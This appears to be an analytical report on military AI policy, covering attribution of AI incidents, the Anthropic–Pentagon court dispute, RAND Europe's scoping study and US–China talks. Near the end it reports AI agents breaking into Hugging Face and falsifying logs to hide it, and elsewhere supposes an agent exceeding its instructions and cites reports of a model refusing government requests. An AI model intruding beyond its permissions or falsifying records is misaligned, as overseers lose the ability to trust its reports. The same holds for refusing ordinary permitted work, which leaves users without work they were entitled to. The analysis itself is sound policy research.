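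"Offence" can also mean either attacking software or attacking territory, and those who attack software may be defending territory. If an invading army depends on AI to find targets, the defenders gain from fooling it. Weak AI security favours the side that relies less on AI, which may be either the invader or the defender. The finding is therefore most convincing for a country like Britain, which intends to rely heavily on AI to defend itself.

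The technology for attacking AI is spreading to non-state groups, which makes attackers even harder to identify. A ministry that might once have suspected two or three governments would have to consider many more suspects. Civilian safeguards could help a little. If commercial models reliably refused to assist such attacks, fewer amateurs could carry them out, and investigators would have fewer suspects to consider.

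The last finding is that an attacker could accidentally hit nuclear command systems that share communications with conventional forces. AI makes this harder to avoid if the attacker cannot tell which parts of the network depend on the software it is corrupting.

These findings are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it will. RAND's recommendations include sharing information with allies, reviewing serious incidents, preparing fallback systems, and agreeing on red lines and channels of communication with adversaries. Fallback systems are probably the safest investment, because they help whether a failure is an accident or an attack. A red line against attacking military AI is much harder to enforce if the victim cannot tell which it was.

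### Malfunction or attack?

RAND expects confusion between malfunctions and attacks to make miscalculation and mistrust more likely. A 2020 opinion article in IEEE Spectrum raised a third possibility, that two systems have driven each other into strange behaviour although neither has a fault.

AI agents that act over the internet can also make it hard to tell whether an intrusion was deliberate and who was behind it. Suppose an agent that a company in one country is testing gets into a government portal in another. The agent may have exceeded its instructions, a criminal may have hijacked it, or an intelligence service may have directed it, using the company as cover. The portal's own records might look much the same in each case.

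Those records may do little to help investigators tell an accident from an attack. Setting the criminal aside, suppose they initially think an accident is four times as likely as an attack, which puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. They then find that the agent browsed irrelevant pages and took nothing. If 60 per cent of accidents and 30 per cent of attacks leave such a trail, the odds of an accident double to eight to one, and the chance of an attack falls to 11 per cent. But a spy who has read published reports of earlier accidents can imitate one. If 60 per cent of attacks now leave the same trail, the chance of an attack stays at 20 per cent.

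The most useful evidence is probably in the company's own records of what its staff asked the agent to do and what the agent did next. If so, the victim's government would depend on a foreign company for an explanation, perhaps when the two countries were already close to fighting. Even an honest company may need days to provide one, and the victim might not believe it, particularly if the company also supplies the other country's armed forces.

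Civilian incident reporting could therefore become useful in diplomacy. Developers could agree in advance to preserve their agents' records, give a foreign government a contact available at any hour, and let an outside expert examine the evidence. Publishing all the evidence would be less wise because it would help the imitator in the example. These are inferences from an invented case, and a state directing an attack would have a strong motive to withhold the true records from the investigator.

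### Should the two fields work more closely together?

Boulanin and colleagues think civilian developers can do much more for international peace and security. They drew on events between 2022 and 2025 and the views of more than 200 experts from universities, industry, governments and international organisations. One of their examples is the misuse of technology whose developers may never have thought about foreign policy. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, a fake recording circulated in which a pro-European candidate appeared to discuss rigging the vote. He lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia, but it is disputed whether the recording decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved.

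Boulanin and colleagues propose "responsible innovation", which means looking for possible harms during research and changing the design or release to reduce them. For example, a developer about to release a powerful model for anyone to download could consider how this might affect military competition. The researchers want large companies to explain how they assess risk and to make it safer for outsiders to test their models, and they want universities to teach students how their work affects society.

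Boulanin and colleagues also acknowledge that good practice is uneven. Small and medium-sized firms commonly told them that military uses of their products were rarely a top priority, and that they felt much less able than big companies to address those uses. A company that takes more care may lose business to one that takes less, so Boulanin and colleagues conclude that governments have to set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally. That is sensible for misuse and accidents but less promising for competition between states, because the governments that would set the standards also buy military AI.

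*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes a different contribution, better tools for checking agreements. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No equivalent measurement exists for AI, and research into what happens inside models has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Civilian researchers are well placed to develop such tools, which would help states even if they trusted each other very little.

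The case against closer ties between civilian AI safety and national security is that they may change safety work more than they change the military. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts from risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, developed early methods for setting them. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers can then estimate the risk of a design and compare it with the limit.

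Starr thought that specialists in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. They say that claims about an arms race with China and speculation about human extinction have become reasons to put AI into military systems that would fail older standards. They add that the field uses established engineering terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", in much weaker senses. A system can then appear to meet defence standards when nobody has shown that it does.

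This argument deserves serious attention, and the US defence secretary's remark that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment fits it well. However, the paper is mainly a conceptual and historical critique. To measure how far thresholds have fallen, researchers would have to compare what armed forces require of AI-enabled weapons with what they required of similar weapons before. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is reasonable for a reactor's control system, but in targeting, officers without software also make fatal mistakes, so a commander needs to know which method leads to fewer of them.

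Their older standards would not solve the strategic problem either. A limit on accidental deaths covers the lorry drivers in the earlier example, but not the danger that an opponent will launch its missiles because it fears losing them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of who sets the limits reached the American courts in 2026. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain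 risk, which would bar it from defence work, or to use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

It won the first case on 27 August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had kept negotiating with the company while calling it a danger.

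The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law can apply to a supplier without bad intentions. The majority considered it enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that lives might depend on it. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

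Anthropic and the Pentagon both based their arguments on Claude's unreliability, but Anthropic worried that it would act when it should not, while the Pentagon worried that it would refuse when soldiers needed it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a report on the hearing in May, quotes one judge calling the model "still unpredictable", a description that would also fit its competitors.

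The evidence of refusals was fairly limited. Claude had declined some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court gave weight to such refusals anyway. The court also reasoned that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, although the government no longer claimed that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

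The Pentagon's broader argument does not depend on those refusals. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. A commander could find out during a battle that a contract forbids the next step. But Anthropic's limits were in writing from the start, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The uncertainty was therefore a good reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude.

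Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court in October to reconsider. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a designation. OpenAI's published limits are some evidence against this prediction, since the company announced them four months after the designation and they resemble the ones Anthropic defended. The two companies' terms may still differ despite the similar wording, for example on who decides whether a person or the software is directing a weapon.

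By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had already agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One company's refusal can therefore keep its own model out of a weapon, but it won't stop a willing competitor from supplying one.

If democratic institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable, as Khlaaf and Myers West argue, then neither a company's contract nor a defence secretary's order is a good substitute. Congress could settle the matter by law, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses.

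Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

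## How is a scoping study made, and how much can it establish?

Governments often have to set policy on military AI before researchers can tell them much about its effects. They can start with a scoping study, a short review that maps a question, the evidence on it and the gaps in that evidence before fuller research or a decision. Such a study is quick and cheap, and suits a ministry that does not yet know which questions to ask. It seldom establishes how large or how likely an effect is.

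In a scoping study of whether decision-support software makes commanders more likely to escalate, researchers would find out who has studied the question, what mechanisms they propose and where they disagree. In a systematic review, they would fix their search terms and selection rules in advance, look for every study that met the rules, judge the quality of each and, if possible, combine the results. In an experiment, they would give the software to some officers and not to others, then compare the two groups' decisions. Intelligence analysts would look at a particular country. They might use intercepted messages to judge whether Russian headquarters have such software, and would state how confident they are.

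A systematic review would currently have little to combine, because the experiments on AI and escalation use different models, games and measures. A scoping study can still draw on these experiments, together with theory, history and interviews.

### Four weeks in 2024

Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Ministry of Defence's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit commissioned a scoping study from RAND Europe in March 2024. They wanted a first look at the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI, to be followed by more detailed work that would inform Britain's dealings with other countries. Black and colleagues had four weeks to do the study. RAND published it in September, and the government published it in October as an "independent report".

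Black and colleagues searched databases with combinations of keywords and made a long list of 1,500 academic papers and reports. They kept the 200 or so that seemed most relevant and took notes on each under set headings, such as strategic effects and ways to reduce risk. They also covered the national policies of nine countries, including China and Russia, and searched separately for work on how states had managed other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and rivalry in space. They interviewed 54 people, for up to an hour each, and drew on seven workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries. They met the sponsors every week and consulted them when revising the framework.

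This was a narrative review, in which researchers select and summarise sources using their own judgement. Black and colleagues chose this method because they were short of time. The set headings made their notes more consistent, but there was no written rule for deciding which 200 sources were the most relevant. Suppose half of the 1,500 sources predicted that AI would make war more likely, and the reviewers were twice as likely to select those sources as the others. The short list would contain about 133 sources that made this prediction and 67 that did not, even though the full set was evenly divided. There is no sign that this happened, but nobody can repeat the selection to check without a written rule.

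### A map of possible effects

The study's main product is a framework for sorting the effects of AI. Some effects are general, such as those that AI safety researchers study, and would matter even if no army used AI. Others are specific to military use, and some concern a single domain or issue, such as nuclear deterrence. Black and colleagues then look at how military AI affects individual states, the competition between them and the international system.

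The study separates each state's potential for advantage from its propensity for advantage. Potential is raw capacity, which depends on the state's society, economy, defence organisations and military capability. Propensity is how well the state turns that capacity into results through good strategy, coordination between departments and clear signals to others.

Invented figures show why the difference matters. State A has a potential of 100 and turns 30 per cent of it into results, which gives 30. State B has half the potential but uses 70 per cent of it, which gives 35. If AI raises A's potential by 10 per cent, A gets 33 and is still behind. If AI instead helps A's government analyse intelligence and coordinate its departments, so that it uses 40 per cent of its original potential, A gets 40 and overtakes B. Scharre's argument that armies gain most by learning how to use a technology is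 largely about propensity.

Effects also vary with the type of actor. Black and colleagues distinguish superpowers, medium powers such as Britain, small states and non-state groups, and they compare democracies with authoritarian governments. They also consider relations between these actors, from alliances through deterrence, crises and conventional war to nuclear war and the return to peace.

Cheap attack drones appear in several parts of this framework. They add mass to a state's own forces. A state can also give them to an armed group, as Iran has done with the Houthis in Yemen. Black and colleagues suggest that a sponsor that controls the algorithms may gain more control over the group. The sponsor can still deny responsibility for an attack, while its opponent has to defend expensive ships against cheap weapons. A naval planner might notice only the cost of defending the ships, and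 a diplomat only the difficulty of attributing attacks, so it helps that the framework includes both.

The framework is much less useful for prediction. In their list of economic effects, Black and colleagues say that AI could lift millions of people in emerging economies out of poverty, but also that automation could hold these economies back by reducing demand for cheap labour. They do not say which of these plausible outcomes is more likely. Because the framework allows for either, no event could show that it is wrong. It works as a checklist, and to test it, researchers would first have to add claims about when each effect occurs.

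### Ten priorities without likelihoods

Black and colleagues selected ten issues for governments to act on and singled out some as having the greatest potential impact.

| Part of the framework | Priority issue | Singled out? |
|---|---|---|
| National | Economic disruption and economic warfare | No |
| National | Manipulation of information, for example with deepfakes | Yes |
| National | Changes in defence productivity, mass and lethality | No |
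| International, by type of actor | Erosion of the rules-based order and its institutions | No |
| International, by type of actor | Repression with AI, and the export of tools for it | No |
| International, by type of actor | More powerful non-state groups, for example with bioweapons | Yes |
| International, by type of conflict | Changes in the offence–defence balance | Yes |
| International, by type of conflict | Effects on escalation | Yes |
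| International, by type of conflict | Effects on nuclear weapons and deterrence | Yes |
| Long-term trend | Artificial general intelligence whose goals conflict with ours | Yes |

They also grade the possible impact of each issue. An issue is "significant" if it could put a country at a disadvantage in competition short of war, "severe" if it could do so in a conventional war, and "catastrophic" if it could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. The two lower grades depend more on the kind of conflict than on how much harm is done. If the definitions are taken literally, a slight disadvantage in a conventional war would be severe, while an economic collapse that never led to fighting might be only significant.

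Black and colleagues gave no likelihoods because they thought they were too uncertain to estimate. That was honest, but impact alone is a poor basis for setting priorities. Suppose one danger would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, while another would do 20 units and has a 30 per cent chance. The expected harms are 1 and 6, so the smaller danger deserves more attention. But if the chance of the larger one could be anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, its expected harm could be anything from 1 to 100, and nobody can say which danger should come first. Singling out six issues out of ten also leaves a ministry to do much of the prioritising itself.

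A more serious weakness is how they chose the ten issues. They looked for prominent themes in the interviews and literature, and for the dangers that most concerned experts. Yet they had begun by complaining that a few high-profile subjects dominate the debate, and a method that picks out what experts already worry about will tend to repeat that pattern. They included artificial general intelligence partly because it is so prominent. Their list still differs from the debate in some ways, since it does not treat lethal autonomous weapons as a separate issue and it includes more mundane uses of AI under defence productivity.

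### Choosing a policy when nobody knows the odds

Black and colleagues distinguish two ways of setting priorities. *Risk-based methods* multiply the probability of each outcome by its impact, which makes sense when people have good estimates of both. With *uncertainty-based methods*, people look for a policy they would not badly regret in any plausible future. Black and colleagues think uncertainty-based methods are the more promising starting point for military AI, and that governments can move towards detailed risk modelling as the evidence improves. They did not have time to apply either method fully.

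Suppose a defence ministry uses an uncertainty-based method to choose between adopting AI quickly, waiting, and adopting it while keeping fallbacks, such as staff who can still plan an operation without the software. The AI may prove reliable or brittle, meaning that it works in tests but fails when conditions change. A policy's regret is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same future.

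| Policy | Payoff if AI is reliable | Payoff if AI is brittle | Regret if reliable | Regret if brittle | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | 10 | −8 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Waiting | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Adoption with fallbacks | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The ministry picks adoption with fallbacks, the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This policy is close to the best in both futures, though it is the best in neither, and the ministry can choose it without estimating how likely each future is.

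A risk-based method often gives the same answer. If p is the probability that AI proves reliable, the expected payoffs are 18p − 8 for fast adoption, 3 − p for waiting and 5p + 2 for adoption with fallbacks. Adoption with fallbacks therefore has the highest expected payoff when p is between about 17 and 77 per cent. If a ministry thinks p is 50 per cent, more testing would change its decision only if the results moved its estimate outside that range.

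But adding a policy to the list can change which of the others the method favors. Suppose an official adds a fourth policy, spending the money on decoys and jamming that exploit weaknesses in rivals' AI. Its payoff is 0 if AI proves reliable and 12 if it proves brittle. The best payoff in the brittle future rises from 3 to 12, so the other three policies each have 9 more points of regret there. The largest regrets are now 20 for fast adoption, 9 for waiting, and 10 for adoption with fallbacks and for the new policy. By this method the ministry should now wait, even though it does not choose the new policy and the payoffs of the original three have not changed.

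Decision theorists have long considered this a flaw in the rule. It also means that if a scoping study overlooks an option or a possible future, the analysts who later rely on the study may recommend a different policy.

Black and colleagues also suggest assumption-based planning, in which planners list the assumptions that a policy depends on, decide what would warn them that one is failing, and prepare for that case. This method does not require payoffs. For example, adoption with fallbacks depends on staff remembering how to work without the software. A ministry could check this by switching the software off during exercises.

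Other researchers have looked for policies that would work in several possible futures. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a European report, identifies twenty policy options after considering five paths for AI, from a plateau in progress to systems that automate their own improvement. Mazarr and Agachi's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025) surveys existing AI strategies and proposes several "no-regret steps". Strictly, a no-regret step would be the best choice in every future, and none of the policies in the table is. The phrase is more reasonable if it means a step worth taking whatever happens.

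The payoffs are hard to estimate. In 2026, RAND argued that countries that adopt advanced AI early could fall behind later adopters that manage the risks better, if the resulting disruption is harmful enough. If so, the payoff of 10 for fast adoption may be too high.

### What 54 interviews can show

Interviewing 54 people is a good way to find issues. If one expert in 20 would mention a particular danger, and the researchers pick their interviewees at random, the chance that none of the 54 mentions it is 0.95⁵⁴, or about 6 per cent. But if only Chinese military planners would mention it, interviewing more people from other groups will not reveal it.

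According to the study's list of interviewees, 19 of the 54 worked for the British government or army, eight of them in the two ministries that had commissioned the study. Another 13 worked for companies, six of them for a single AI firm, Adarga. Most of the others were at universities and think tanks in Britain, the United States and continental Europe. Nobody on the list worked for a Russian, Chinese or Indian organisation. Black and colleagues read about Chinese and Russian policy, but they could not ask a Chinese officer how he or she viewed a British system, which is a large gap for research on how opponents react to each other.

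Interviews are much worse for measuring a danger than for finding it, because experts who read the same papers and attend the same meetings tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n experts estimates the size of a danger, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If all the experts are equally good, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from

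n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

experts whose errors are unrelated. With 54 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. Interviewing another 54 people from the same circles would still leave the figure below five, so it would be better to find people with different training and different sources.

The other sources also overlapped with the research team. James Black, who led the study, spoke at two of the seven workshops and gave evidence to both parliamentary inquiries. RAND helped to organise a third workshop, and one of the interviewees was an associate of RAND Europe. Jouan, Palicka and Black, two of whom also worked on the study, wrote RAND Europe's evidence to Parliament on defence AI. Many other people spoke at these events, so the events did add information, but counting every source overstates how many were independent.

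When Black and colleagues report that experts are worried, they show what experts believe. Those beliefs can also be a reasonable first guide to a subject with little direct evidence, since some of the experts will know about secret programmes or failed tests. They become misleading when a later reader treats the worry as a finding. Black and colleagues warn against this themselves, and say the subject has "a lot of hype" but "comparatively little hard evidence".

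Black and colleagues nevertheless call for urgent action, arguing that governments cannot wait for perfect clarity. Urgent action is easiest to defend when the steps are cheap or easy to reverse, such as setting up a hotline. Buying a weapon that will be in service for 30 years requires better evidence than a scoping study can provide. To get that evidence, they recommend wargames, detailed studies of particular risks, comparisons of countries' strengths, and exercises in which a separate team looks for flaws in a proposed policy.

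### The sponsor's interests

The two ministries that paid for the study also reviewed a draft. They had a stake in its conclusions, because since 2022 government policy had been for the armed forces to adopt AI faster and for Britain to lead in shaping how other countries use it. The study recommends both, and its proposals include ways to speed up British adoption, slow down adversaries and influence international rules.

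This does not show that the sponsors influenced the conclusions. A neutral team might have recommended the same things, and some of the study's remarks are unwelcome to a ministry, such as its warnings about acute shortages of AI expertise in government. Working closely with officials also made the study more likely to answer a question they had. The sponsors probably influenced the question more than the answers. A team working for a peace group might have considered which military uses of AI Britain should give up, and one working for a Gulf state might have focused more on how to buy AI without depending on the seller.

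### Two other ways to map the subject

Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, they instead summarised years of the institute's own research and discussions with states, then turned them into a ten-step "road map" for governments. They call it evidence-based, but their footnotes mostly cite UNIDIR's own publications, so readers have to check those to judge the evidence. The road map also favours talks under UN auspices and training programmes for states, both areas in which UNIDIR already works.

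The institute's contact with a wide range of states showed that countries disagree about what counts as military, which a mainly British and allied group could easily miss. In some countries, the armed forces help with policing, border control and the fight against organised crime, while others limit them much more strictly to defence and combat. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore count support for the police as a military operation. Black and colleagues mostly leave out domestic crime because they consider it a matter for the police. That is sensible for Britain, but a government whose soldiers patrol its cities might overlook its army's use of face-recognition software if it relied on their study.

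*Responsible by Design* (2025) is the work of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched at an international summit in 2023. The commission had a chair, 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers, and it deliberated for about 16 months. It met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. Early in 2025 it invited outsiders to criticise a draft. That summer it held a "silent procedure", which in diplomacy usually means that a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. Ministries from six countries, the International Committee of the Red Cross and critics such as Heidy Khlaaf commented during these two stages.

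This is a good way to find wording that governments with different interests can accept. It is less suitable for settling disputed facts, because a claim can stay in if nobody objects strongly enough, and a true one may be left out because it is awkward.

| | Black and colleagues | Persi Paoli and colleagues | GC REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Four weeks | Draws on years of earlier work | About 16 months |
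| Main sources | About 200 publications and 54 interviewees | UNIDIR's own research and discussions with states | Commissioners, expert advisers and meetings in five regions |
| Sponsors | British defence and foreign ministries | Seven governments and Microsoft, which fund the UNIDIR programme | Dutch foreign ministry, with support from other institutions |
| Best use | Finding issues and gaps | Learning how different states see the subject | Finding principles that many governments can accept |

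All three studies include the danger of unintended escalation, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because some of the same people contributed to more than one of them. Persi Paoli was interviewed for the RAND study and advised GC REAIM. Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear crisis games, was also interviewed for the RAND study and was a GC REAIM commissioner. GC REAIM also cites the UNIDIR road map. The British foreign ministry co-commissioned the RAND study, supported GC REAIM's activities and commented on its draft.

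A government could check for shared blind spots fairly cheaply by commissioning a second scoping study from a team outside this network, perhaps in India or Brazil, and withholding the first study's list of issues until that team had finished. If both teams named the same danger, that would be better evidence that it belongs on the list. An issue that only one team named would be a good subject for the next round of research.

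## How do governments use this research when they deal with one another?

Governments use strategic research on military AI mainly as a source of proposals for talks, such as hotlines, pledges of human control and common definitions. By December 2026 the largest powers had agreed to some of these in outline but had published almost no details. Alarming events, such as the release of a model with unusual hacking abilities, seem to have done more than research to get these powers to talk.

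### Three families of measures

Black and colleagues gave the British government a toolkit with three kinds of measures. The first speeds up Britain's own adoption of military AI and makes its forces more resilient to misuse. The second restricts or slows adoption by adversaries, or makes it more expensive for them. The third shapes international rules and contains six of the eight priority actions. Under it, Britain would, among other things, build confidence with competitors such as China, seek broad agreement on responsible behaviour before any binding treaty, and work in smaller groups on urgent nuclear and biological risks.

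Export controls can undercut talks on AI risk. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI. According to four people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

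The same conflict returned in 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Three days later President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to the American side, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insists that this agreement has nothing to do with competition.

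The two subjects stay separate only if both governments treat them that way, and each suspects the other's motives. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In September, Trump told reporters that Beijing wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

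Negotiations can succeed under pressure. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe and also offered to negotiate over them. Eight years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban that whole class of missile. NATO could bargain with the missiles because it was willing to give them up. Bessent did not offer to relax the chip limits in return for anything. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times also expect further curbs to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, which would weaken the limits as leverage over time.

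Rapid adoption can weaken reassurance too. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September Defence Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The announcement came seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese planner could see the new command grow but had no way to observe whether anyone was keeping the promise not to let AI be autonomous. A government that wanted to reassure a rival could begin with much less alarming uses of AI, such as software that predicts when a lorry will break down, because they do not threaten the rival's missiles.

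### How a finding becomes a proposal

Diplomats often have to turn a research finding about what people believe into a rule about what people do. For example, Wong and colleagues found that people may misread the behaviour of machines. Officials first have to choose an event that could cause a misreading, such as a drone turning towards a warship. They then need a rule that would prevent the misreading, such as keeping a minimum distance, and somebody to negotiate it, in this case probably the two navies. An older agreement to copy helps, because officers and lawyers already know how it works.

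| Danger | Proposal | Earlier arrangement | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misread what a machine is doing | Rules for encounters, advance notice and hotlines | US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Largely, because the behaviour is visible |
| A machine launches a nuclear weapon | A pledge of human control | US–Russian pledge to stop aiming missiles at each other, 1994 | Hardly at all |
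| Nobody knows what a rival's AI can do or why it failed | Shared terms and incident reports | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986, and a nuclear glossary, 2015 | In part, if the victim finds evidence of its own |

Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet warships had to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or what weapons they carried. A version for uncrewed vessels could set a minimum distance, require a signal that nobody is aboard, and require each navy to announce large trials in advance. Each side would have to program these rules into its vessels and test them together. Compliance would be fairly easy to check because radar can measure how close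 a drone came, without anyone inspecting its software.

Such rules prevent mistakes better than they prevent harassment. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, although the 1972 agreement was still in force. Hotlines, too, are useful only if both governments want to talk. The Russian and American defence ministers spoke by telephone the day after the collision, but a month earlier China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

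### Promising human control

Governments that pledge human control must say which decisions the pledge covers. It is much easier to say that a person must order a nuclear launch than to set rules for the software that selects which sensor readings that person sees.

The pledge would also be very hard to verify. In 1994 President Clinton and President Yeltsin promised to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The promise was still easy to make, and if both sides kept it, a missile launched by accident was less likely to hit a city. A government that promises human control could show visitors a command post or publish its procedures, but it could switch on an automatic mode after the visitors left. Schwartz and Horowitz found that British MPs were less willing to resist a nuclear threat when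 it was automated, which gives a government a reason to keep that option. The pledge may have more effect at home, where officers and legislators can cite it against a plan to automate.

### Reporting incidents

Agreeing on shared terms is the most modest of these proposals. In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a common glossary of nuclear terms. The United States and China have not done the same for AI. In a September 2026 fact sheet, the White House announced that both governments would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the American side used, according to Al Bayan. In the same fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised "a constructive relationship of strategic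 stability". The fact sheet also covers coal and tariffs, so "strategic stability" clearly has its loose diplomatic meaning here.

Incident reporting is more ambitious. After the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents that could spread radioactive material across borders. Such accidents are hard to hide because neighbouring countries can measure the radiation themselves. AI incidents leave less independent evidence. According to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. A developer that wants to report an incident honestly may therefore be relying on false records.

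Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other and probably some dedicated technical staff. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for notification would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings instead expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

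Suppose AI agents break into foreign systems by accident 1,000 times a year, and ten of these intrusions could make the victim's government suspect an attack. If both sides report everything, only 1 per cent of the notices matter, and officials may stop reading them. If they report only cases of serious harm, they might send 20 notices but miss five of the ten, because an intrusion into a military network can frighten a government without doing any damage. A threshold based on the target might work better. Reporting every intrusion into a military, government or power network could produce 60 notices and include nine of the ten.

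A government's notice that an intrusion was accidental would be more believable if it came before the victim discovered the intrusion. A spy usually loses by alerting the victim, so an early notice is some evidence of an accident, and much stronger evidence than an explanation given only after being caught.

CSIS found in its crisis games that ignorance of a rival's algorithms made escalation more likely only once fighting had begun. This suggests that governments would need an incident channel most during a war, but they are most likely to use it in peacetime and may close it when war starts. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

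### Summits and United Nations votes

Most international texts on military AI since 2023 have come from the UN General Assembly, an American-led Political Declaration, and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Text | Support | Refusals and abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | – |
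| Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China and Russia had not endorsed it |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China did not endorse it |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain | The United States and China did not sign |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 states | Against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States. Abstained: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
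| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 states | Against: Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States. Another 44 abstained |

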